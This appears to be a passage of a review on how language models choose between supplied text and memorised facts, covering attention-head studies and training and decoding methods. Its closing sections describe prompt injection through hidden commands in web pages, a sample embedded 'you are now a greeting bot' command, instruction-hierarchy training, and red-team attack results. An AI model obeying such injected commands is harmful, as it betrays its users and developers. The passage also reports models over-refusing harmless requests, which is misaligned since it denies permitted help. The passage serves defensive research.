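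Older base models responded very differently. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave eight of them a false sentence about a capital city and a question. The table shows how often four of these models answered from memory:

| Base model | No instruction (%) | Told to use memory (%) | Told to use the context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
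| Pythia 12B | 59.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 | 36.0 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Telling these four models to use memory made them use it less. For three of them, the opposite instruction had almost the same effect, perhaps because both instructions mention the "given context". Only Llama 2 7B responded differently to the two instructions.

Age can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 7B also appears in Li and colleagues' tests, where the instruction to use memory raised its score on capitals from 22.3% to 60.3%. Some base models therefore seem to link the words of an instruction to the choice of source, but the link seems to depend heavily on the prompt's layout and wording. Tuning may make that link more reliable rather than create it. Instruction data in Llama 3's pretraining text could also account for some of it.

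### Memory heads and context heads

The direction at layer 16 controls the choice, but other parts of the network have to supply the two answers. Jin and colleagues traced the answers to particular attention heads, mainly in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200.

Researchers first blocked attention from the last word to different parts of the prompt. Suppose the context says that the capital of France is Rome and the model is about to answer "Paris". In the middle and later layers, blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, as expected. Blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less probable. The network apparently used the country's name in the false sentence to recall the real capital.

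To score individual heads, they used path patching, a more targeted form of activation patching. For the context's answer, it works as follows:

1. Run the normal prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it again with a placeholder instead of "Rome", and save those outputs too.
3. Run the normal prompt once more with every head fixed at its normal output, except for one head that gets its output from the second run.

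The score is the amount by which this one change reduces the lead of the context's answer:

S = (p_c − p_m) − (p_c′ − p_m′)

Here p_c and p_m are the probabilities of the context's answer and the memorised answer before the change, and p_c′ and p_m′ are the probabilities after it. As a made-up example, if "Rome" falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and "Paris" rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the score is 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35. A similar procedure scores each head's contribution to the memorised answer.

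Jin and colleagues distinguish context heads, which favour the supplied context, from memory heads, which favour the model's memory. Both kinds are in the middle and later layers. To test the heads' effect, the researchers switched off those working against the source they wanted the model to use, usually around 5% of all heads. On the capitals test, switching off context heads raised the average share of answers from memory across the eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%, while switching off memory heads raised the share from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

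The heads found with questions about capitals also affected questions about official languages, countries and continents, so they aren't specific to one kind of fact, but the effect was often weaker. When GPT-2 XL had to name the country a city is in, switching off heads raised its use of memory only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

In a further experiment, the prompt contained one sentence naming a country's true capital and one naming a false capital. GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but it copied the answer from the sentence that agreed with its memory and no longer recalled it from the country's name. So when a model gives its memorised answer, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model recalled it or copied it from the prompt.

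### Heads that do both jobs

Jin and colleagues suggest that memory heads and context heads exclude each other. Li and colleagues found that the same head can favour memory in one prompt and the context in another. They switched off heads in a small Gemma model, first with a single false sentence about a capital and then with a long passage supporting the same falsehood:

| Head switched off | Change in probability of the context's answer, single sentence | Change with a long passage |
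|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

These four heads had the largest effects of this kind in the single-sentence test. Without the head in layer 9, the context's answer became more probable in one test and less probable in the other, so that head had been supporting memory against the short claim and the context in the long passage. (The paper's text calls the heads in this table "context heads" in the single-sentence case, although its numbers imply the reverse. The change of role is clear either way.)

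Switching off many heads together can also help less than switching off a few. With long passages, the unmodified model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the best single head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

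Li and colleagues explain how one head could acquire two jobs with a small theoretical model. It has two layers with one head each and learns two tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In a conflict, both tasks apply at once. The second head attends to the copied word with strength C₁ and to the subject with strength C₂, and adds the two answers to the output with strengths C₃ and C₄. The model gives the memorised answer if

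exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and the context's answer otherwise. With C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the left side is 7.4 and the right side is 5.4, so the context wins. Raising C₄ to 3, as more training on that fact might, brings the right side to 8.2, and memory wins.

In this theoretical model, removing the first head turns the second from a copying head into a recall head. Switching off both because each looks like a context head would remove a head that had started to help with recall. Li and colleagues avoid this by saving the outputs of a few heads in an undisturbed run, then adding or subtracting scaled versions of those outputs in a second run. With this method, Llama 2 7B's average accuracy in giving the true answer despite a long false passage rose from 0.2% to 83.0%, compared with 19.8% when it was instructed to use memory. The theoretical model is much simpler than a real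 network, but this result is consistent with the idea that a head's role depends on what it receives from earlier layers.

### The same heads before and after tuning

The experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Li and colleagues examined heads only in base models. Pandere and colleagues used the three pairs of small models from their behavioural tests to examine whether tuning had "rewired" the models, so that different heads matter afterwards, or "gated" them, so that the same heads matter but have more or less influence.

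For each version, they estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the balance between the false answer and the true one. They then took the ten top heads in each version and calculated the overlap:

J = heads in both lists / heads in either list

If two lists of ten share eight heads, J is 8/12, or 0.67. The researchers decided in advance to call anything above 0.6 high and anything below 0.3 low. They applied the same measure to the 50 most important connections between parts of the network:

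| Model | Overlap of heads | Overlap of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The head figures average the overlap for context heads and memory heads. All of them are far above chance, since two random lists of ten would rarely reach an overlap of 0.05. The "high" rating is less certain for Qwen, whose figure is right at the cut-off. Its two versions share eight of their ten top context heads, but only seven of their ten top memory heads, an overlap of 0.54.

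The result for connections depends even more on how many the researchers compare. The overlap is 0.67 in all three models for the top 10 connections, but falls to between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top 1,000. So the strongest connections mostly stay the same after tuning, while many weaker ones change. Pandere and colleagues therefore call this result ambiguous in Qwen and Gemma.

Overlap shows that the same heads look important, not that they affect the answer. The researchers therefore replaced the outputs of each version's five top context heads with their average values, which removes what is specific to the prompt. Only the single-sentence falsehoods feature in this test:

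| Model | Follows the context normally (%) | Change without the top five context heads (points) | Change without five random heads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 67.5 | −31 | 0 |
| Llama, tuned | 26.3 | −10 | −1 |
| Qwen, base | 64.5 | −41 | −3 |
| Qwen, tuned | 22.0 | −12 | +2 |
| Gemma, base | 87.0 | −83 | 0 |
| Gemma, tuned | 36.9 | −34 | 0 |

(The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the upper half of the network.)

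The drops are smaller in the tuned models, but those models followed the false sentence less often to begin with. As a share of the normal rate, the drops are similar, at 46% and 38% for Llama, 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 95% and 92% for Gemma. This is the best evidence that the context heads keep their function after tuning. The memory heads had smaller effects, and in Llama those effects were no larger than those of some random sets of heads.

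The researchers tried three ways of strengthening or weakening each kind of head in six models, and the answers moved in the predicted direction in all 36 cases. They put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 2³⁶, but that figure is too extreme because the tests reuse the same heads and models and so aren't independent.

The experiments make wholesale rewiring during tuning unlikely, but they don't identify the change that made the tuned models more resistant to short falsehoods. Pandere and colleagues attribute this resistance to a slight reweighting of heads towards memory. However, on their scale from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head, the average shift was only −0.009 for Llama and −0.046 for Gemma, and Qwen shifted towards context by +0.003. The scale measures the balance between a head's two effects, so it would miss a head whose effects both weakened.

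These findings also cover only single-token answers and the models' default behaviour, since the prompts contained no instruction about sources. Pandere and colleagues expect methods for controlling base models to work on tuned ones too, which is plausible given the overlap. Minder and colleagues provide more direct evidence of such a transfer, although their direction transferred from a tuned model to a base model.

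### Where tuning changes the network

The heads that matter in these conflicts are late in the network. In the tuned models, the typical head is in layer 22 of 28 for Llama, 31 of 36 for Qwen and 28 of 34 for Gemma. Tuning moved the typical position by at most two layers. Pandere and colleagues contrast this with *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* by Wu and colleagues (2024), which found that instruction tuning makes most of its changes in the lower and middle layers.

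The two findings are compatible if tuning mainly changes the layers that interpret the prompt and leaves the heads that fetch the answer mostly unchanged. Minder and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, layers 12 to 16 of 32 carry the instruction and layer 24 helps to load the answer. If tuning adjusted the lower and middle layers so that "ignore the context" shifted the value along u further, the late heads could produce a different answer without changing much.

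Nobody has tested this explanation on a single model. Wu and colleagues studied instruction following in general, Pandere and colleagues left out the instruction, and Minder and colleagues analysed a model with extra training on the task. One test would be to put the lower half of an ordinary tuned model into its base version and see whether an instruction about sources then changes the number. The result would be hard to interpret if the two halves didn't work together, so the combined model would first need to be tested on a control prompt with no conflict.

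## How can models be made to follow instructions about sources more reliably?

The most direct approach is to train a model on the same passages with opposite instructions. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B this way and reached a pair accuracy of about 90%. Most other methods change how much a model relies on the context regardless of what the prompt asks for, so they can make it better at following "use only the text above" but worse at following "ignore the text above".

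### Training on altered facts

Developers can keep a model from answering training questions from memory by changing facts in some of the passages supplied with the questions. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, which introduces a training method called KAFT (knowledge-aware fine-tuning). The method is meant to make a model answer from the passage when it is relevant and from memory when it is not. In the paper, a passage is relevant only if it implies an answer to the question, so a passage on the right subject can still be irrelevant.

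In one training item, the question is in which country officials met to dissolve the Warsaw Pact. The real answer is Hungary. The researchers had a language model invent a false answer, Russia, and then replaced every "Hungary" in the passage with it. In KAFT's format, the wanted response to such a question depends on the passage:

| Passage in the prompt | Wanted response |
|---|---|
| Says that the officials met in Hungary | Hungary (from context) |
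| Altered to say that they met in Russia | Russia (from context) |
| Doesn't contain the answer | The base model's own answer (irrelevant context) |
| None | The base model's own answer (empty context) |

For the last two rows, the researchers asked the base model the question without a passage and used its reply as the target, even if it was wrong. Using the true answer would sometimes have required the model to produce a fact that was neither in the passage nor in its memory, which would have taught it that passages are often useless.

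KAFT was tested on questions that all the base models could answer from memory, using passages altered to contradict those answers. The largest model, PaLM 540B, followed the altered passages 24 times as often after KAFT as after ordinary fine-tuning, which trained it to give the true answer whatever the passage said. The ordinary version therefore followed the passage in at most about 4% of cases. KAFT also made PaLM six times as likely to avoid taking an answer from an irrelevant passage, though this test checked only whether most of the reply's words came from the passage, not whether the reply was right.

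Most of the gain came from the altered passages, but cleaner data helped a lot without them. These are the context-following rates of models trained with no altered passages at all:

| Training data | PaLM 62B (%) | T5 XXL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True answer required with every passage | 15 | 37 |
| Passage treated as relevant if it contains the answer | 20 | 51 |
| Stricter check that the passage supports the answer | 33 | 54 |
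| Stricter check, and no examples from TriviaQA | 52 | 69 |

TriviaQA's passages come from a search system, and many mention the answer without supporting it. The models in the last row did best even though the test uses TriviaQA questions. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding that models relied more on memory when their training passages often lacked the answer.

Training on falsehoods could also make a model memorise them. Li and colleagues checked by asking the training questions again without a passage. PaLM 540B gave the invented answer to 0.7% of them after KAFT, compared with 0.6% before. Lee and colleagues later found, similarly, that models tuned on false facts memorised them less when the training examples included passages stating those facts. Having the passage in the prompt seems to let a model learn to copy from it instead of memorising the answer.

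KAFT makes models rely more on relevant passages in all cases. Training fixes which source takes priority, so a user who wants the model's own answer despite a relevant passage is asking for the opposite of what the model learned.

### One answer from each source

A model can avoid choosing between the supplied passage and the knowledge stored in its parameters by giving an answer from each. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 models to do this for every question, labelling the two answers "contextual" and "parametric". One training question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The original passage is about Ukraine, and the altered version attributes Ukraine's borders to Brazil. Given the altered version, the model should answer "contextual: Brazil, parametric: Ukraine". When the passage is empty or comes from an unrelated article, the contextual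 answer should be "unanswerable" and the parametric answer should still be "Ukraine".

The researchers tried different mixtures of these examples on the 11-billion-weight T5:

| Passages in the training data | Right contextual answer, altered passage (%) | Both answers the same, altered passage (%) | "Unanswerable" with an unrelated passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and altered | 76.92 | 92.45 | – |
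| Original, empty and unrelated | 64.62 | 99.71 | 35.60 |
| All four | 84.91 | 18.46 | 99.49 |

When trained on only some of the examples, the model filled in both labels but mostly wrote the same answer twice. It needed examples of all four kinds of passage to separate the two answers. A model trained on the same mixture to give a single answer from the passage scored 84.98% on altered passages, so the two-answer format didn't itself make the model better at reading them.

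These results imply that pair accuracy could be at most about 81.5% if a program deleted whichever of the two answers the user didn't ask for. The system would fail on every question where the two answers were the same, because the altered passage never gives the true answer.

The second, parametric answer also may not come only from memory. In one example, the question is who the man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians* is. The model's parametric answer was Scott Disick when the passage named Jonathan Cheban, but Kanye West after the researchers changed that name to Jason Momoa, even though the model's memory was the same for both prompts. The model is also trained to give the dataset's correct answer as its parametric answer, rather than what it would have said without a passage, so some of the training teaches new facts.

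Still, this is one of the few methods here that makes either instruction easy to carry out. A person or a program can pick the answer with the right label, so the model doesn't have to interpret the instruction. The method also shows the user when the two sources disagree. But the format suits questions with short answers. It's hard to see how a model would write two versions of a long report, one from each source, without mixing them.

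### Where altered data stops helping

Both of these studies trained and tested models on question answering. Goyal and colleagues instead added altered passages to general instruction-tuning data, to see whether this would stop the late drop in reliance on the context. The theory behind that drop suggests it should, because when a passage gives Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, a model that attends to "Thailand" and recalls Bangkok gets a high loss. Training then no longer pushes attention away from the passage.

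The amount of added data mattered. The researchers added altered passages equal to 10% of the Alpaca dataset, which clearly improved results on altered biographies that closely resemble the added examples. Adding only 1% to the larger TULU dataset brought minimal improvement, and reliance on the context continued to fall. Neither mixture helped with altered quotations, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". So the models had learned to copy swapped names from passages, but not to let the prompt override memory in general.

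On Alpaca, the added data also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading-comprehension test, from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that SQuAD's passages agree with known facts, while the added data discourages answers that do. If every added passage contradicts the truth, a model can fit the new examples equally well by giving the answer from the passage or by avoiding the answer it remembers, but only the first approach works on SQuAD.

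*DisentQA* offers some support for this. Its training data had almost three unaltered passages for each altered one, and adding the altered ones to a single-answer model's training data raised its accuracy on unaltered passages slightly, from 79.34% to 80.73%. Developers who want to train on altered facts should probably include the original versions too. The comparison with Goyal and colleagues' models isn't exact, since they learned many tasks and the *DisentQA* model learned only one. A change in answer style could also explain part of the fall on SQuAD.

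Goyal and colleagues' other remedy keeps the data unchanged but restricts which weights can change. In an attention head, the query and key weights determine where the head attends, and the value weights determine what information it passes on. They updated only the query and key weights, to keep the model from memorising facts in the tuning data through its value weights. This improved reliance on the context for invented world events but not for biographies or quotations, and it could lower scores on standard benchmarks. Like altering the data, it also encourages the model to rely on the context indiscriminately, because the training doesn't indicate when a user would prefer the model's memory.

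### Tuning with and without passages

Lee and colleagues changed what the data teaches without altering the facts. They tuned two copies of each base model on about 29,000 examples, one copy with supporting passages and one without.

Across 11 tests that supplied a passage, the copies tuned with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average. Their largest average gain was on the context-memory conflicts described earlier. But Llama 2's score on T-REx, a test of simple facts, fell from 69.8 to 60.2, and Qwen 2.5's score on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several passages, fell from 60.0 to 54.2. The two copies of Llama 3.1 scored almost the same on seven general tests of language understanding (68.4 and 68.2).

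The researchers also found that the copy tuned with passages put most of its attention on the passage while producing 60.6% of the words in its responses, compared with 23.6% for the other copy. They then ran each copy with and without the passage and compared its internal vectors. On a scale where 1 means the passage did not change the vectors' direction, the copy tuned with passages averaged 0.55 and the other averaged 0.83.

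The copy tuned with passages did worse on questions without passages, so neither copy is ideal for a developer whose users only sometimes supply a document.

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. They first trained a single model on a mixture, holding the total number of examples fixed. As the share of examples with passages increased, scores on questions with a passage generally rose and scores on questions without one fell a little. An even split gave the best balance. They then kept the two copies separate and chose which one answered each question by whether the prompt had a passage. This averaged 56.7, against 55.6 for the best mixed model.

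A gain of 1.1 points is small given the need to run two models, although the researchers saw a similar pattern with LoRA, which would let both versions share most of their weights. The routing rule is a bigger problem for instructions about sources, because it would send a prompt that contains a document and a request to ignore it to the copy that relies most on documents. Routing prompts by the instruction instead would be a simple change and might make the system's reliance on documents follow the instruction, but the researchers didn't test this. Lee and colleagues also assume that the passages are reliable.

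### Rewarding the right answer

Retrieved passages are often wrong or irrelevant. *Knowledgeable-R1*, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to rely on the knowledge in its parameters instead.

An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. But a model given a convincing false passage may never produce the correct answer. If the passage gives London as the capital of France and the model answers "London" in all four attempts, every reward is 0 and ordinary reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reinforce.

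The researchers get round this by borrowing answers from a different prompt:

1. The model answers the question several times without the passage.
2. It answers several times with the passage.
3. The software takes the answers from step 1 and calculates how probable the model would find them if the passage were in the prompt. Training can then raise or lower that probability.

For the third step, the software compares each answer with a pool that contains the answers from both prompts. The advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces an answer, is

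A = (R − mean of the pool) / standard deviation of the pool

where R is the answer's reward. In the France example, suppose that the model without the passage answers "Paris" three times and "Lyon" once. The pool has three rewards of 1 and five of 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48:

| Answer | How often | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "London", given with the passage | 4 | 0 | −0.77 |
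| "Paris", given without it | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| "Lyon", given without it | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

Training now makes "Paris" more probable in a prompt that contains the false passage, although the model never gave that answer there.

Two further adjustments keep the balance between sources. Answers that the model gave with the passage also get an advantage relative to each other, which favours the passage when both sources are right. The software multiplies the penalty for wrong answers from memory, such as "Lyon", by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, so that a few mistakes don't stop the model from using its memory. In training on ConFiQA, the benchmark for the main tests, β fell to 0.01 within eight steps and stayed there, which removed almost all of the penalty.

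These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Test | No passage, untrained (%) | Passage, untrained (%) | Passage, ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | Passage, Knowledgeable-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True passage, one-step questions | 31.67 | 74.35 | 80.03 | 80.90 |
| True passage, multi-step questions | 27.72 | 65.68 | 77.56 | 75.08 |
| False passage, one-step questions | 32.31 | 11.31 | 26.01 | 29.40 |
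| False passage, multi-step questions | 25.93 | 13.47 | 26.94 | 43.94 |

When the passage was false, training helped a lot on multi-step questions but added only about 3 points on one-step questions, where the trained model still did slightly worse than the untrained model did without a passage. On multi-step questions, it did much better than the untrained model did without a passage, so it must have learned to do more than ignore the passage, perhaps to use the parts that were still true.

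The abstract reports a 22.89% improvement in "counterfactual scenarios", but this figure is only for Qwen on questions it could already answer without a passage. Across all questions with false passages, the average advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning works out to 12.7 points for Qwen and 8.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The abstract also says that accuracy doesn't suffer when the passage is right, but Llama scored 73.76% on multi-step questions with true passages, versus 78.05% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers say that giving more weight to answers based on the passage closes this gap and keeps most of the benefit.

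It is less clear how the model recognises a false passage. In these results, the training and test passages come from the same benchmark, with equal numbers of true and false ones, so the model could have learned to detect signs of how the false ones were made. There is some evidence that the skill is broader than that. A model trained on 99% true passages still handled false ones better than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the method also helped on two sets of multi-step questions that weren't in the training data.

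Knowledgeable-R1 trains a model to rely on whichever source is likely to be right, rather than to rely more on one source in general or to follow the instruction. That is the better goal for a user who wants the truth. But if the instruction is to use only the text above, this reward favours "Paris" and penalises "London", so it trains the model to disobey. A developer could keep the sampling method and change the reward, giving 1 to the answer from the source named in the prompt. The training data would need to pair the same passage with instructions to use each source, because otherwise the model could earn the reward while ignoring the instruction.

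### Context-aware decoding

Retraining isn't always possible, and some methods instead change the probabilities of the next word while the model is answering. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for every word, once with the context and once without. The difference shows what the context contributed, and the method exaggerates it:

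p_new(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

Here y is a possible next word, c is the context and x is everything else in the prompt and the answer so far. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. If α is 0, the model's usual probabilities with the context are unchanged. The larger α is, the more the method favours words that the context made more probable. The same rule can be written with logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities, as (1 + α) times the score with the context minus α times the score without it.

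Shi and colleagues give the example of a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, the LLaMA model still answered "Two", which was correct before 2022. With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | Without the document | With the document | New probability, α = 0.5 | New probability, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
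| Two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

With α = 1, the formula gives 0.40 × (0.40 / 0.10) = 1.6 for "Three", 0.50 × (0.50 / 0.80) = 0.31 for "Two", and 0.10 for "Four". Dividing each by their sum, 2.01, gives the last column. The document had raised the probability of "Three", but "Two" was still the top choice until the method was applied.

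The effect was much larger in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. NQ-Swap is the set of altered passages that Longpre and colleagues' method produces, and NQ has the same kind of question with unaltered passages:

| Model | NQ-Swap, normal (%) | NQ-Swap, context-aware (%) | NQ, normal (%) | NQ, context-aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B (base) | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 3B (tuned) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 80.3 |
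| FLAN-T5 11B (tuned) | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA improved by 10 points even on the unaltered passages, so the method was correcting more than a tendency to answer from memory. FLAN-T5 already used the passages well, so it had less to gain. Its score fell slightly on the unaltered passages, which Shi and colleagues attribute to NQ being part of its tuning data. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proposes a version of the method meant to prevent regressions.

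When c is a document, context-aware decoding makes the model rely on it more in all cases, so it would work against an instruction to ignore the document. But c can also be the instruction itself. In their test on altered quotations, Shi and colleagues used as c an instruction such as a request for a quote ending in "early", and left only "Better late than" for the second run, which omits c. This raised LLaMA 30B's score from 25.8% to 50.6% and the larger FLAN-T5's from 82.0% to 88.7%. The method can therefore strengthen an instruction as well as a passage, and it did so on a task where adding altered passages to the training data had not helped.

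The same could be done with an instruction about sources. A developer would keep the document in both runs and leave out only the sentence "Ignore the document" in the second. Suppose that "Paris" has a probability of 0.2 without that sentence and 0.4 with it, and "London" has the remaining probability. With α = 1, "Paris" rises to 0.64 and becomes the answer. The model would then rely on the document or on its memory according to the user's instruction. The experiments in *Trusting Your Evidence* don't include this case. Because the method magnifies whatever effect the instruction has, it would make models like GPT-2 XL, which used memory less when told to use it, follow the instruction even less well.

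### Steering with two small models

Context-aware decoding depends on the model's own response to the context, which may be weak. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, take the signal from two much smaller models instead. They fine-tune one to follow the context and the other to follow its memory, and add the difference between their scores to those of the large model:

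new score = s_large + α × (s_context − s_memory)

In a made-up example, the large model gives "Paris" a score of 4 and "London" a score of 2, which makes "Paris" 88% probable if these are the only options. The difference between the small models' scores is +3 for "London" and −3 for "Paris". With α = 0.5, the large model's scores become 3.5 for "London" and 2.5 for "Paris", so "London" is now 73% probable. With α = −0.5, "Paris" rises to 99%, so changing α can push the answer towards either source.

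The researchers steered Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B with models about a tenth of their size. In their tests, the model chose between the answer in the context and the one it had given from memory. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives extra weight to questions the researchers expected to be hard, such as those about well-known subjects. Guessing would score about 50, so a score below that shows a preference for memory.

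| Test and model | No change | Prompting | Context-aware decoding | Two small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3 70B | 38.13 | 53.10 | 37.04 | 66.72 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen 2.5 72B | 42.58 | 52.32 | 67.68 | 89.26 |
| PopQA, Llama 3 70B | 34.32 | 57.07 | 32.69 | 66.24 |
| PopQA, Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.59 | 54.63 | 67.80 | 92.24 |

Context-aware decoding slightly lowered Llama's score but raised that of Qwen, an equally large model, by about 25 points. Wang and colleagues argue that large models rely so heavily on their training that comparing a model's predictions with and without the source gives too weak a signal. That may be true of Llama, but size alone can't explain it, given Qwen's gain.

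On MuSiQue, the unsteered Llama chose the context's answer in 55.08% of cases when a single sentence supported it, but in only 30.00% when a whole paragraph did. By contrast, Xie and colleagues and Pandere and colleagues found that longer, more detailed passages were more persuasive. The test's two-option format or the way GPT-4o-mini wrote the paragraphs might explain the difference, so these numbers may not hold elsewhere.

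Steering towards memory also worked. With α at −2, the score fell by 15.9 points for Llama and 32.8 for Qwen. Strong settings somewhat reduced general ability. On part of MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Qwen scored 86.45 without steering, 85.00 at −2 and 83.06 at +2, but it lost less than 1 point at +0.5. Small models with 3 billion weights steered Qwen about as well as those with 7 billion.

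The method needs only the large model's word probabilities, not its weights. The researchers applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose interface gave them the probabilities of the top five tokens. Rescoring just those five raised the model's score on MuSiQue from 51.24 to 93.45. The method wouldn't work with a provider that reveals no probabilities, and in an open-ended answer the word the user wants might not be in the top five.

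Steering with small models, like steering along one internal direction, changes reliance on the supplied text uniformly at any given setting. The words in the prompt don't change α, so to make reliance follow an instruction, a developer would have to add a program that reads the prompt and chooses a positive or negative value. Recognising "use only the text above" is easy, but an instruction such as "use the report for the sales figures and your own knowledge for the history" calls for different settings in different parts of one answer. If the user simply wants the document ignored, the program could leave it out of the prompt, which removes the conflict without steering.

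## When should an instruction about sources be overruled?

An instruction about sources can be wrong to follow for two reasons. First, it may come from a person or text with no authority to give it. Suppose a user asks for the model's own knowledge, and a web page the model retrieves contains the sentence "Answer only from this page." The model should follow the user's instruction. Second, the instruction may come from a user who has the authority to give it, but lead to a false answer because the supplied text is wrong. OpenAI has a fairly clear rule about authority and has trained models to follow it. False texts are a harder problem, and there are reasonable arguments for at least three policies.

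### Why ordinary tuning leaves the line unclear

Chat markers show where the user's message begins and ends, but a document the user pastes in is inside the same markers as the request. Only training can teach the model that one part is a request and the other is something to read.

Ordinary instruction tuning does little to teach a model to obey the user's commands but not those in supplied text. A typical passage in the training data, such as the one about glaciers in Illinois, contains no commands, so a model that obeyed every command in the prompt would get the same low loss on that example as one that obeyed only the user.

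Outsiders can exploit a model by hiding commands in a web page or email it is likely to read, which is known as prompt injection. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare current models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its input by source. The system message, which the application's developer writes, comes first, followed by the user's messages and then text from third parties, such as search results and the output of other software tools. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot set up to sell cars should reply in Spanish if the user asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for $1.

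To create training data for compatible instructions, the researchers started with requests that had several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish." They split up each request, put the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

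Some of the examples involve text that the model should only process. In one, the system message asks for the main verbs in some sentences, which tell the model that it is now a greeting bot and must output a greeting. The target response is "are, output", two verbs from that text. To get such responses, the researchers added a warning to treat any instructions in the text as data, and had GPT-4 discard responses that still obeyed the text. They then left the warning out of the training prompts so that the model would learn to behave as if it were always there.

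The model resisted attacks better than a copy tuned without this data in all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of attack that the data didn't include. Training also worked much better than describing the ranking in a system message. But the model more often refused or ignored harmless requests that resembled attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

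Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a formula. OpenAI now reserves the system level for its own messages and puts developers just below it, so the order is system, developer, user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i. Then, working down from the top,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

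A pharmacy's developer might tell a chatbot to answer only from the supplied leaflet. If a user asks for a reply in Spanish, the model should follow both instructions by answering from the leaflet in Spanish. If the user tells it to ignore the leaflet, the model can't follow both, so it should follow the developer's instruction.

The formula, read literally, also drops the request for Spanish if the user makes both requests in the same message, because it treats all instructions of the same rank as a single set. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reject only the conflicting part and still help with the rest, which is presumably what the pharmacy would want.

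### Newer training results

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on easy tasks, such as including a certain word or not revealing a code, so that failures would mostly come from mishandling conflicts between instructions. A program checked each response. During training, a second model wrote lower-ranked messages that conflicted with higher-ranked instructions, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised them to make it fail.

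| Measure | GPT-5-Mini (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking respected, average over 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Developer's instruction respected over the user's | 83 | 95 |
| System instruction respected over the developer's | 86 | 86 |
| Injected instructions resisted, OpenAI's internal test | 44 | 100 |
| Tasks on which a human attacker succeeded | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71 | 66 |

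The test with human attackers is the most convincing, because the attackers could revise their messages after each failure and earned a bonus for success. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the improved model, compared with 33 against the original, and still succeeded less often. The perfect score on OpenAI's internal test is weaker evidence, since its attacks are fixed. When the researchers trained another model to attack the improved one, the attacking model's success rate gradually climbed.

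To discourage needless refusals, the training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer had said was not confidential. Without these examples, the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals was 83.1% instead of 95.0%.

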